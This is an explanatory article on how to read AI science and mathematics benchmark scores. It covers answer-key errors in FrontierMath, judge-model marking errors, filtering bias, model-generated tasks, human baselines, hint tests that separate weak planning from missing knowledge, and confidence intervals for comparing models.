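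In that article, Epoch AI tried to find out how many of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 the models of the time could solve at all. GPT-5 solved 29% in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, but the last 16 runs added only 1.5 percentage points. Together, the models had solved 165 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI estimated that the total would stay below 70% no matter how many times the models were run. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for those models.

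Extra attempts don't help a model solve a problem if the answer key is wrong or the problem is too hard. Epoch AI had GPT-5 try ten unsolved problems another 100 times each, and it solved none, a result that could have either cause. Checking whether the failed attempts kept arriving at the same answer would have been more informative.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists two errors that came to light in January 2026, one in the marking of a Tier 4 problem and one in the wording of another. Both had affected scores. A third error, found the same month, was in the statement of a public problem. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written. Different models are very unlikely to produce the same 12-digit number by chance, so the fourth check can catch this kind of error.

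Epoch AI then used AI to review the whole set. On May 11, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The team believed that most of the flags were valid but had people check them before changing any scores. Version 2 followed on June 12, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final counts:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left | Share corrected or removed |
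|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Epoch AI removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems but fewer than 2% of the others, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the rankings stayed similar but every model's score rose. Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Tier 4 scores rose a lot for models with published results on both versions. GPT-5.2 scored 17% on the original at its highest reasoning setting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and 32% on version 2, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page, which doesn't give the setting. GPT-5.5 went from 35.4% in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* to about 75% in The Decoder's *Claude Fable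 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

The corrections can explain most, but not all, of the rise in GPT-5.5's score. Its original score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems, and its new score to about 31 of the remaining 41. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in Tier 4, so the corrections could have brought GPT-5.5 to 29 at most, and different settings or luck must explain the rest.

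At least one model has since scored 100% on the corrected Tier 4. This is good evidence that the answer keys are now right, since if any were wrong, the model would have had to make the same mistakes as the authors to get that score.

### How wrong keys limit a score

Suppose that a share *w* of the keys are wrong and that a model solves a share *a* of the problems correctly. If it never matches a wrong key by accident, and if the wrong keys are spread evenly over easy and hard problems, its score is

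score = (1 − *w*) × *a*.

If 20% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores 80%. The errors also shrink the differences between models' scores. Two models that solve 95% and 75% of the problems would score 76% and 60%, so a gap of 20 percentage points becomes 16.

Wrong answer keys are hardest to find while models are weak. In this set, where 20% of the keys are wrong, a model that solves 30% of the problems is marked wrong on 76% of them, and wrong keys cause only about a quarter of those failures. A model that solves 95% is marked wrong on 24%, and wrong keys cause 20 of those 24 points. Reviewers who check a weak model's failures therefore find mostly real mistakes by the model, while those who check a very strong model's failures find mostly errors in the benchmark. This may help explain why Epoch AI's estimates were so low until 2026.

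A model could score above 58% on FrontierMath despite the faults in 42% of its problems, because some of the faults were in the wording and a model can sometimes guess what an author meant. In Tiers 1 to 3, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025, and the audit later left 57% unchanged. The match may be a coincidence, since these need not be the same problems, but errors in the problems probably explain much of what had looked like a limit on the models' ability.

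### Testing the marker

A marker can reject a correct answer even when the key is right. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examines errors in both the key and the marking for Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 problems from mathematics olympiads, and presents a revised set called Omni-MATH-2.

A mathematician read every problem twice. The team edited 647 problems (14.6%), mostly to repair formatting or add missing information, and tagged 247 as unsuitable for ordinary marking. Some of these required a proof, although the key contained only a short final answer. Others depended on a picture that the dataset didn't include. For 28 of the 61 picture problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. Omni-Judge, the judge model that came with the benchmark, marked 27 of these 28 replies wrong, and GPT-5 mini, a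 stronger judge, marked all 28 wrong.

The team then had both judges mark five models' answers to the 4,181 remaining problems. For GPT-5's answers, the judges disagreed 338 times. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that 14 came from errors in the dataset. Among the others, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of cases, usually because it didn't recognize two forms of the same answer. One of its mistakes was over a fraction that the model had simplified differently from the key. In a harder case, the key was

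Σ min(*n* + 1 − *i*, 2*i* − 1), summed over *i* from 1 to *n*,

and GPT-5 had simplified it to *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For *n* = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 rounded up is also 7. The two expressions are equal for every *n*, but Omni-Judge marked the answer wrong because it contained a rounding function and the key didn't.

The 96.4% applies only to disagreements between the two judges, which were 8% of GPT-5's answers. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge wrongly marked about 7% of the answers in this way. The true error rate could be higher, because the team didn't examine answers on which the judges agreed.

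Errors of this size changed the results. Gemini 3 Pro took first place when GPT-5 mini was the judge, but not when Omni-Judge was. The judges differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where one model's score varied by 12 percentage points. People who design research tasks should therefore test the judge on answers to their hardest questions, because easy ones may not expose its errors.

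The disagreements also exposed faults that the mathematician's reading had missed or hadn't covered. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key listed four pairs, none with a number above 3. GPT-5 gave a general rule that produces many more, including 9 and 2, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 81 + 4 = 85. GPT-5 mini marked this correct answer wrong because it had been told to trust the key. Three other problems had ambiguous wording that the mathematicians noticed only when they tried to solve them, so the first check requires an expert to solve the task and not just read it.

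Computer-checked proofs remove the need to compare two forms of an answer, but someone still has to state the problem correctly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 conjectures written in Lean, a language in which a program can verify proofs. An existing project had translated 50 of them, and Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18. The 18 passed an initial review, but Epoch AI's staff aren't Lean experts and warn that errors may exist. If a translation is wrong, Lean can accept a valid proof of a different statement.

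### Discarding the tasks that models solve

Designers often keep only the tasks that current models fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did before sending questions to reviewers. This makes a benchmark harder and delays saturation, but it also raises the share of tasks that contain errors.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft tasks have wrong answer keys, and a model solves 80% of the other 950. Discarding every task the model gets right removes 760 sound tasks and leaves 190, along with all 50 faulty ones. The share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%, so even a perfect solver could score only 79%. Having an expert find and repair the faulty tasks before the filtering prevents this.

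Filtering also biases the comparison between models. If two models each solve 80% of the drafts but fail different ones, a benchmark built from the first model's failures will make the first model look much worse than the second. Designers can reduce this bias by filtering with several models from different developers. They should also name those models and either report their scores separately or leave them out of the ranking.

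### Tasks that a model writes and revises

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) filters tasks as part of an automatic process that also tries to remove shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote 50 tasks in computational biology, 50 in materials science and 50 in clinical imaging.

The model first decides what kind of data and analysis a task should involve, drawing on existing benchmarks and published research. It then plans the question, builds the data files and calculates the answer. The same model attempts the task three times and judges whether it has a clear answer that can be checked and how hard it is. A task counts as hard if all three attempts fail. If the task isn't both checkable and hard, the model uses the records of the attempts to revise it, for up to ten rounds. Lessons from each task carry over to later ones.

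One task was to count the molecules in a biological sample. Laboratories attach a short DNA barcode to each molecule before copying it, so counting the distinct barcodes gives the number of original molecules. That count solved the first version of the task. The revision added reading errors that changed some barcodes, so one molecule could look like several. All three attempts at the revision failed because the agents counted the altered barcodes as new molecules. Real data contain such errors, so the revision also made the task more realistic.

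Opus 4.8's tasks were harder than the human-made benchmarks used as the starting point. Ten models averaged 57% on its computational biology tasks and 70% on its materials science tasks, compared with 80% and 96% on the human-made ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks were easier than Opus 4.8's, with averages of 74% in computational biology and 78% in materials science. Each task cost between $22 and $114 to produce, which is little compared with the cost of the 40 hours of expert work behind a typical CritPt challenge.

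The scores in materials science also fit the expected bias against the model that did the filtering:

| Model attempting the tasks | Human-made tasks | Tasks from Opus 4.8 | Tasks from GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 62.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.3% | 85.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 80.0% | 89.3% |

The three models did almost equally well on the human-made tasks, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each came last on the tasks it had made, with GPT-5.6 Sol behind even the older GPT-5.5. In the other two fields, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than Opus 4.8 on its own tasks, so the bias isn't equally strong in every field.

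Some tasks may look hard only because of bad luck. If a model solves a task half the time, it has a one-in-eight chance of failing three attempts in a row. If the revisions made no difference, the chance of that happening at least once in ten rounds would be

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74%.

A wrong answer key is a more serious concern. The model writes the key, and if the key is wrong, its own attempts will probably fail to match it. The task then looks hard, and it will be accepted unless the model judges that it lacks a clear answer. Kim and colleagues had the two models rate all the tasks, and both gave the generated ones higher average scores for quality than the human-made ones. But in materials science, the rating for whether a task has a clear, reproducible answer was 4.76 out of 5 for the human-made tasks, 3.49 for Opus 4.8's and 3.93 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. The same two models had written the generated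 tasks, so when rating them they may have overlooked the same flaws they missed when writing them.

Newer models also soon found the tasks easier. Across the three fields, Claude Opus 5 averaged 82% on the tasks generated by Opus 4.8, which had scored 62% on them. GPT-6 Astra averaged 94% on the tasks generated by GPT-5.6 Sol. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest continuing to generate new tasks with newer models. For now, a system like this seems most useful for drafting tasks and finding shortcuts, with experts still solving each task before it enters the benchmark.

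### Comparing models with people

A human baseline measures how well people do on the same tasks. Without one, readers can't tell whether a model's score of 40% is impressive. Baselines are expensive because research tasks take a long time and few people are qualified to do them. If three experts each spent six hours on every task in a 100-task benchmark, at $100 an hour, the baseline would cost $180,000.

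Epoch AI obtained a cheaper human baseline by holding a competition at MIT. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about 40 people in eight teams had four and a half hours to solve 23 FrontierMath problems. They could search the web and write code but couldn't use generative AI. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants got $150 each. If each prize was for a whole team, the payments totaled about $6,000, or roughly $33 per participant-hour.

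The average team solved 19% of the problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini, then among the best models on the benchmark, solved 22%. Together, the teams solved 35%. Epoch AI gives reasons to doubt both team figures as a measure of human performance. The average is probably too low because the advanced problems covered four fields, and no team had an expert in all four. The combined figure is probably too high because people had up to eight chances at each problem, while the model had one.

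The competition also had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark. Adjusting for this raised the two human figures to about 30% and 52%, and Epoch AI's best guess was between 30% and 50%. But the same adjustment put o4-mini at 37%, when it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. The adjustment therefore seems unreliable, and the human range is only a rough guess.

A human baseline also depends on who counts as an expert. In the competition, experts could be people with a graduate degree in the field or current doctoral students. Roughly half the participants were undergraduates, many with strong records in mathematics contests. A professor who works on the exact topic might do far better than any of them, and one in a neighboring field might do worse. A report of a human baseline should therefore describe the participants' training, how closely it matched the tasks,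 and what they were paid.

Each team of five also had only about one person-hour per problem, although a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. The result is therefore weak evidence of what talented people could do in a week. The competition took place before the audit. If errors were as common among its 23 problems as in the rest of the benchmark, about ten were faulty, and some teams may have lost points for correct answers.

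When designers can't afford an expert baseline, they can still compare models with one another or a starter solution. They can also report how long they think the task would take an expert, as long as they label the figure as an estimate. But they shouldn't describe a model as above or below expert level.

The first check, in which an expert attempts each task from the brief alone, also provides a small human baseline without extra work. Designers should publish how many of these attempts succeeded and how long they took, including the failed ones. If they count only the tasks that the expert solved, the human score will necessarily be 100%.

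## Reading the scores: planning, knowledge and the comparison with closed questions

Models have usually scored well on exam questions and badly on research tasks. Many readers conclude that models know a lot of science but can't plan research. FrontierScience, a benchmark from OpenAI, is useful for testing this conclusion because it includes both formats.

### Two formats in one benchmark

FrontierScience covers physics, chemistry and biology. Former medalists and national coaches from international science olympiads wrote its 100 Olympiad questions, which have short answers such as a number, a formula or a phrase. Doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote its 60 Research questions. These are subproblems that might come up during a research project, and each should take at least three to five hours.

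In *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 marks both the Olympiad and Research sets. It compares Olympiad answers with a reference answer and scores Research answers out of ten using a rubric, with seven points counting as a pass.

In the first evaluation, at the turn of 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* gives figures for other models:

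| Model | Olympiad | Research | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71% | 18% | 53 |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 16% | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 12% | under 1% | 11–12 |

GPT-4o has by far the smallest gap, but only because it did badly on both sets. The gap can't be larger than the Olympiad score, and it must shrink as the Research score approaches 100%. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how closely a model's research ability matches its examination ability. The four models rank in the same order on both sets, which suggests that the two formats measure overlapping abilities.

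### Other explanations for the gap

The Research questions may simply be harder. International olympiads are contests for school students, while the Research questions draw on the specialties of working scientists. Wang and colleagues didn't test people on either set. If human specialists also scored 50 points lower on the Research questions, the gap wouldn't be evidence of anything specific to models.

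The scores in each set also depend partly on how strictly the team screened out questions that models did well on. During development, the team tried draft questions on OpenAI's internal models. Writers had to change an Olympiad question if a model answered it correctly, and they discarded or substantially changed a Research question if a model scored highly on it.

Subject mix probably matters less. The Research set has equal numbers of questions from each subject, while the Olympiad set has less biology because it is harder to write biology questions with short, checkable answers. But models performed comparably across subjects, so a different mix wouldn't change the scores by anywhere near 50 points.

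The pass mark has a much larger effect. Suppose that a rubric has ten items worth one point each, and that a model has the same independent chance of earning each one. Its chance of getting at least seven points rises steeply with its average:

| Average points out of ten | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | 17% |
| 5.4 | 25% |
| 6.0 | 38% |
| 7.0 | 65% |
| 8.0 | 88% |

By this rough calculation, GPT-5.2's pass rate of 25% would correspond to about 5.4 points out of ten. Real rubric items aren't independent or equally hard, but published results show the same pattern. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on an AI system for long research jobs, gives both measures for two versions of the system. One averaged 6.7 points and passed 55.0% of the Research questions. The other averaged 6.9 and passed 63.3%, so it led by only about a fifth of a point on average score but by eight percentage points on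 pass rate. In *LifeSciBench*, a biology benchmark, the best model earned a normalized score of 0.576 but passed only 36.1% of the tasks.

If FrontierScience reported average points instead of passes, GPT-5.2's gap might be 23 points instead of 52. Olympiad answers don't get partial credit either, so a completely fair comparison would raise the Olympiad score too.

Marking on the Research set is also less reliable. Wang and colleagues expect the set to have a "lower noise ceiling", meaning marking errors limit how high even an excellent model could score. In PhysClosureBench, the physics benchmark described earlier, Mao and colleagues found that human reviewers agreed with the automated marking on 81.8% of selected rubric judgments. Those judgments may not have been typical, since reviewers tend to look at the doubtful ones.

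Random marking errors can't explain most of FrontierScience's gap, however, because an answer can lose some points and still reach the pass mark of seven. If the judge wrongly rejected each item of a perfect answer 10% of the time, the answer would still pass 99% of the time. Marking errors matter more for answers that deserve six or seven points. A judge that is consistently too strict would also distort the scores more than one that makes random errors.

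### How much research is in the Research set?

One Research question concerns phthalocyanines, ring-shaped molecules used as dyes. The model has to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms affects the molecule's properties, and how chemists make such changes. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) includes part of the rubric and a sample answer, which earned 2.5 of the 6 points shown. The answer received no points for an item that required a particular chemical route and an explanation of how the size of a positive ion affects which product forms.

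A model with a perfect plan could still get that item wrong. The models in the first evaluation couldn't browse the web, so they would have to know the chemistry or derive it. Another sample question, on waves in plasmas, requires little planning because it tells the solver which approximation to use and which results to derive from it.

Both examples resemble long exam questions more than the exploratory tasks in the preceding sections. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their questions have constrained problem statements and focus less on coming up with ideas. A low score on the Research set may therefore reflect a lack of specialist knowledge, and the set gives only limited evidence about planning.

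### Newer scores

Scores on the Research set rose quickly in 2026. *Apodex 1.1*, from August, lists 33.9% for GPT-5.5, 38.0% for Meta's Muse Spark and 55.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Apodex's own system scored 55.0% when one agent worked alone and 63.3% when a lead agent could delegate to others. Several stronger models have come out since.

Some of the rise may come from different test conditions. Apodex's system can search the web, unlike the models in the first evaluation. The 60 questions and their rubrics have also been public since December 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. Apodex blocked websites that host benchmark answers, but this doesn't remove anything a model already learned in training. OpenAI kept more than 100 other Research questions private, and comparing scores on the public and private questions would show how much contamination matters.

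The gap between the formats has also narrowed. An earlier system from the same company, Apodex-1.0-H, scored 87.4% on the Olympiad set and 46.7% on the Research set, according to Apodex.

Closed questions aren't always easier than research questions when they come from another benchmark. Apodex 1.1's team of agents scored 63.3% on the Research set and 56.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, while GPT-5.5 scored 33.9% on the Research set and 52.2% on the exam. A comparison between the two kinds of question therefore depends on which questions the designers chose.

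### The record of closed questions

When GPQA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%, well below the experts' 70%. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists 26 models above 90% on the 198-question Diamond set, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%. The top two differ by about half a question. Vals AI, which runs AI evaluations, considers the benchmark saturated and no longer tests new models on it.

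Scores on Humanity's Last Exam still differ between models. In the *Apodex 1.1* comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 64.7%, and several other leading models scored between 48% and 56%.

Even easy closed questions can expose weaknesses in the best models if the test requires consistent answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that at least one model had answered incorrectly. It measures how often a model is right on a single try, and also how often it is right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question:

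| Model and reasoning effort | Single try | Consistently right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 79.3% | 35.3% |

The two settings of GPT-6.2 Astra differ by less than three points on a single try but by 18 points in consistency. Small error rates compound over repeated tries, as they do over a chain of steps. A model that is right 91.2% of the time would be right on all five of five independent tries only 63% of the time.

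Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the exam isn't direct evidence about scientific reasoning. But it adds a third possible reason for low scores on research tasks. A model might know the science and have a good plan, and still fail because it occasionally gets a step wrong that it can usually do.

### Weak planning or missing knowledge?

In the outbreak example, a model could fail because it doesn't know the formula, overlooks the diary entry about testing, does the steps in an unworkable order, or makes an arithmetic mistake. Each of these leads to a wrong final answer and the same score.

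The evidence from earlier benchmarks is mixed. PRL-Bench's judge often attributed failures to wrong concepts and formulas, which suggests missing knowledge. On CritPt's checkpoints, mistakes carried forward from earlier steps explained only a small part of GPT-5's failures. In FrontierScience, Wang and colleagues found faulty reasoning, calculation errors, factual mistakes and poor understanding of specialized concepts.

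Labels like these describe the mistake but not its cause. A model may write down the wrong formula because it never learned the right one, or because it chose one with too little reasoning.

Changing the test conditions gives better evidence of why a model fails. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, its score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad set and from 18% to 25% on the Research set. Longer reasoning can help a model recall or derive a fact, but it can't supply one the model never learned, so at least some of the failures at lower effort had causes other than missing knowledge. However, an older model, o3, did slightly worse on the Research set at high effort than at medium effort.

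A hint test changes the conditions more precisely, by supplying one piece of the solution. If the score rises, the model had scored lower partly because it lacked that piece.

### InnovatorBench: a hint that lowered the score

*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 20 tasks from research on language models, based on 14 influential papers. The benchmark removes the main idea from each paper's code, and the agent has to do better than the paper did, by any method. A baseline solution scores about 0 and the paper's own solution about 80.

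Each task also has an optional hint that describes the paper's solution. The team expects an experienced researcher who follows the hint to earn about 80% of the score. In the main evaluation, the agents couldn't see the hints. The team then ran Claude Sonnet 4 again and showed it each hint at the start:

| Type of task | Without the hint | With the hint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | 25.5 | 15.2 | −10.3 |
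| Filtering data | 30.9 | 16.9 | −14.0 |
| Augmenting data | 22.7 | 1.0 | −21.7 |
| Designing a loss function | 13.0 | 22.7 | +9.7 |
| Designing a reward | 11.6 | 15.1 | +3.5 |
| Building a harness | 36.6 | 21.0 | −15.6 |
| Weighted average | 24.0 | 13.9 | −10.1 |

A loss function measures how wrong a model is during training, and a reward is the score it learns to increase. Wu and colleagues consider tasks about loss functions and rewards the most exploratory. When given a hint, the agent could skip the search for an idea and concentrate on implementing a known one, and its scores rose.

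On the data tasks, the hint led the agent to attempt a method it couldn't implement correctly. Small errors in its training and testing scripts ruined the result. Without the hint, it had used simpler methods that worked better.

The results suggest that the agent's main weakness was execution. Even with the paper's idea, it scored only 22.7 on loss functions, about 57 points below the score expected of an experienced researcher. Without the idea, it scored a further 10 points lower. Garikaparthi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their hinted runs in ResearchGym. But with 20 tasks in six categories, each category has only three or four tasks, so one failed script could account for much of a change in its score.

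The logs also contain failures that look like bad planning. One agent had 21 hours left when it started a training run that needed about ten, but it canceled the run because progress seemed slow. Another started a job on one graphics processor and forgot about it. More than 50 steps later, it started a second job that needed all the processors on the same machine, and the second job ran out of memory. Neither agent needed to know more about machine learning to avoid these mistakes.

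Claude Sonnet 4 came out in 2025, and the REE results show that agents have improved a lot since. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research agents, warns that an older model's score is little guide to how a newer one will perform, and that only tests repeated on later models can show progress. Newer models may also fail for different reasons, so a hint test on one could easily produce a different pattern.

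### LabBench: one sentence that changed the decision

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the company Gamow Labs, tested newer models on 20 tasks built from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent receives the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, and has to interpret them and commit to a next step. A marker then applies 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

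Five agents each attempted every task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, followed by Grok 4.7 with 29.6%. All five agents failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria.

The agents were better at interpreting evidence than at acting on it. They met 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The second kind of criteria may also be harder to meet, because a laboratory usually has many possible next steps and these criteria reward the one it took.

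In one task, four compounds kill cells, and one of them strongly activates a signaling pathway early. The records don't show whether the pathway causes the cells to die or merely responds to the compound. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out but ranked it second. They knew about the experiment, so their mistake was giving it too low a priority.

Reilly and colleagues then chose five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task's brief. For the compounds, the sentence was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." With these additions, GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in all five tasks. Its average score on them rose from about 33% to 64%, although its score on one task rose only from 35% to 40% because it still missed most of the other criteria.

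Because the hints contained no biology, Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. The five correct answers out of five support this, but less strongly than they appear to, because the researchers chose decisions that every agent had failed and ran each hinted task only once. GPT-6 Astra might have got one or two of them right on a second try without any hint. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain all five, since a model with a one-in-five chance on each decision would get all five right about once in 3,000 attempts.

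The hints may have made the tasks clearer, and this is harder to rule out. An agent that ranks experiments by how easy they are, or by how much they might reveal overall, isn't necessarily reasoning badly. The added sentence specified which standard the laboratory had used. If the original brief didn't make that standard clear, it partly caused the failure. Specialists who hadn't seen the laboratory's decision could help settle this by attempting the original version. Gamow Labs also has a commercial interest in showing that models lack this skill, because it offers to produce such tasks for others.

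### Tasks that are easy for people

A hint test starts with a hard task and makes one part easier. Designers can also build a task where only the part they want to test is hard. AARRI-Bench does this with 82 tasks that should be easy for a human researcher but that agents often fail. Wang, Lv and colleagues (*Act As a Real Researcher*, 2026) asked researchers, from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students, to write tasks based on problems they had with agents in their own work.

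In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript and its data, and must give a low score for any serious problem. The data are fabricated, and the trailing decimal digits of all the results are identical. Of the 16 combinations of model and harness, only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code noticed the pattern. The same model in the Hermes Agent harness listed many smaller flaws but missed this one.

Noticing identical digits takes no specialist knowledge and hardly any planning, so a benchmark that sorts every failure into "planning" or "knowledge" would have no category that fits a failure to notice them well. This failure is like those in LabBench and the outbreak example, where the solver has the decisive evidence but doesn't recognize its importance.

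The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in a simple harness called Mini-SWE-Agent, succeeded on 68.3% of the tasks, and the worst succeeded on 51.3%. Newer models might do better. The claim that people find the tasks easy comes from the contributors' own experience, so 68.3% doesn't measure how far agents are behind people. The marking programs rely heavily on matching patterns in the agent's text, so some valid answers may have failed because of their wording. The benchmark's developers admit that this reliance makes the marking less robust.

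### Running a hint test

LabBench and InnovatorBench each compared a task with and without a single hint. Several hints of different kinds can separate more explanations. For the outbreak task, the designers could simulate 50 islands and run each model on all of them under five conditions:

- the original brief
- the brief with a general reminder to check the work
- the brief with a pointer to the evidence, such as "Consider whether the clinic's testing stayed the same"
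- the brief with the formula and an explanation of how to estimate *R*
- the brief with the full method, step by step

The reminder contains no information about the outbreak. It works like a placebo in a drug trial, because any extra sentence might make a model more careful. The table gives invented results for six models that all solve 30% of the islands with the original brief:

| Model | Original | Reminder | Pointer | Formula | Full method |
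|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 32% | 76% | 34% | 84% |
| B | 30% | 28% | 34% | 72% | 82% |
| C | 30% | 32% | 38% | 36% | 80% |
| D | 30% | 30% | 32% | 34% | 38% |
| E | 30% | 66% | 68% | 70% | 74% |
| F | 30% | 32% | 32% | 30% | 12% |

Model A has the knowledge to solve the problem but overlooks the change in testing. GPT-6 Astra's LabBench results fit this pattern, although Reilly and colleagues had no reminder condition for comparison.

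Model B lacks knowledge. It usually identifies the change in testing without help, but it can't work out the total number of infections from the case counts until it is given the formula.

Model C improves only with the full method. It may need both the pointer and the formula, or it may have trouble putting the steps together. To find out which, the designers could supply both without giving the order of the steps. If the score rises to about 80%, the model was missing both pieces. If it stays near 40%, the model has what it needs but can't organize the work, which is direct evidence of weak planning.

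Model D fails even with full instructions. It probably can't carry out the method, but the task could also be faulty, so an expert should follow the same instructions and submit the result to the same marker.

The reminder helps Model E almost as much as anything else does. The model can do the task but isn't careful enough, so a harness that always asks for a final check might fix the problem.

Model F does worse when it has the full method, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on InnovatorBench's data tasks. It may be replacing a crude approach that sometimes works with a better one it can't implement.

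The designers should write the hints before they see any results. Otherwise, they may keep rewording a hint until it works, and each revision may give away more of the answer. They can test a hint by giving it to a model without the clinic's records. If the model can still estimate the share of recorded infections, the hint gives away too much.

They should also choose the tasks at random, or at least rerun the original brief alongside the hinted ones. Tasks chosen because a model failed them tend to look easier the second time, with or without a hint.

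Some benchmarks include a form of hint test. Edison Scientific's *LABBench2*, a set of 1,892 biology tasks unrelated to Gamow Labs' benchmark, requires models to find the right paper or genetic sequence for some of its questions. Evaluators can also supply that material directly, and the difference between the scores with and without it shows how much the model loses by failing to find its sources.

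### How large a lead has to be

In the invented table, model C's rise from 30% to 38% with the pointer might be due to chance alone. Most benchmarks of research tasks are small, so chance has a large effect on their scores.

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 35.7% on CritPt corresponds to 25 of 70 problems. Another 70 problems of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If evaluators repeatedly drew new sets of problems and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate. For a success rate *p* on *n* problems, the interval extends on either side by about

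1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.357 × 0.643/70) ≈ 0.11.

The interval therefore runs from about 25% to 47%. Halving its width would take four times as many problems. Even with GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the uncertainty is noticeable. Epoch AI reported GPT-5's score as 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points, which gives an interval of about ±4 points. On LabBench, which has only 20 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's interval runs from 34% to 48%.

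Wang and colleagues averaged 30 attempts at each FrontierScience Research question, which removes most of the random variation in a model's score on each question. But the set has only 60 questions, and a different 60 might have suited another model better. This may be why GPT-5 beat the newer GPT-5.1 by about six points, which surprised the team.

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is too cautious a comparison when both models attempted the same problems. Some problems are hard for every model and lower both scores together. A paired comparison removes this shared effect by looking only at the problems that one model solved and the other didn't.

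Suppose that model A solves 30 of 70 problems (43%) and model B solves 21 (30%). Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 31% to 54% for A and 19% to 41% for B. But suppose also that 20 of the problems were solved by both models, ten by A alone and one by B alone. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that solved any of those last 11 problems, and a split of ten to one or worse, in either direction, would happen only about 1% of the time. A is therefore almost certainly better on problems of this kind.

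If A had solved only 25 problems, including six that B missed, and B had solved two that A missed, the split would be six to two. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time, so a lead of four problems, or nearly six percentage points, would be weak evidence even in a paired comparison.

In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.3% on the main measure of quality and GPT-6 Astra scored 50.2%. The models' separate intervals were about ±3.5 points, so the intervals for these two overlap. The paired comparison put Gemini's lead at 4.1 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 7.1, which excludes zero. Gemini's lead of 1.3 points over Claude Opus 5.5 had an interval from −1.7 to 4.4, so the evidence doesn't show which of those two is better.

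The same caution applies to comparisons between harnesses. Wang, Lv and colleagues suggest that complex harnesses may hold strong models back, because Claude Opus 4.7 did best on AARRI-Bench in the simplest of three. But it scored 68.3% in that harness and 64.6% in the next-best one, a difference of three tasks out of 82.

When a leaderboard has many models, the top score is probably due in part to luck. If ten equally good models each had a true success rate of 35.7% and independent luck on 70 problems, the best of them would score about 45% on average. The effect is smaller when all the models attempt the same problems, but it doesn't disappear. Evaluators can retest the top few models on new problems before announcing a winner.
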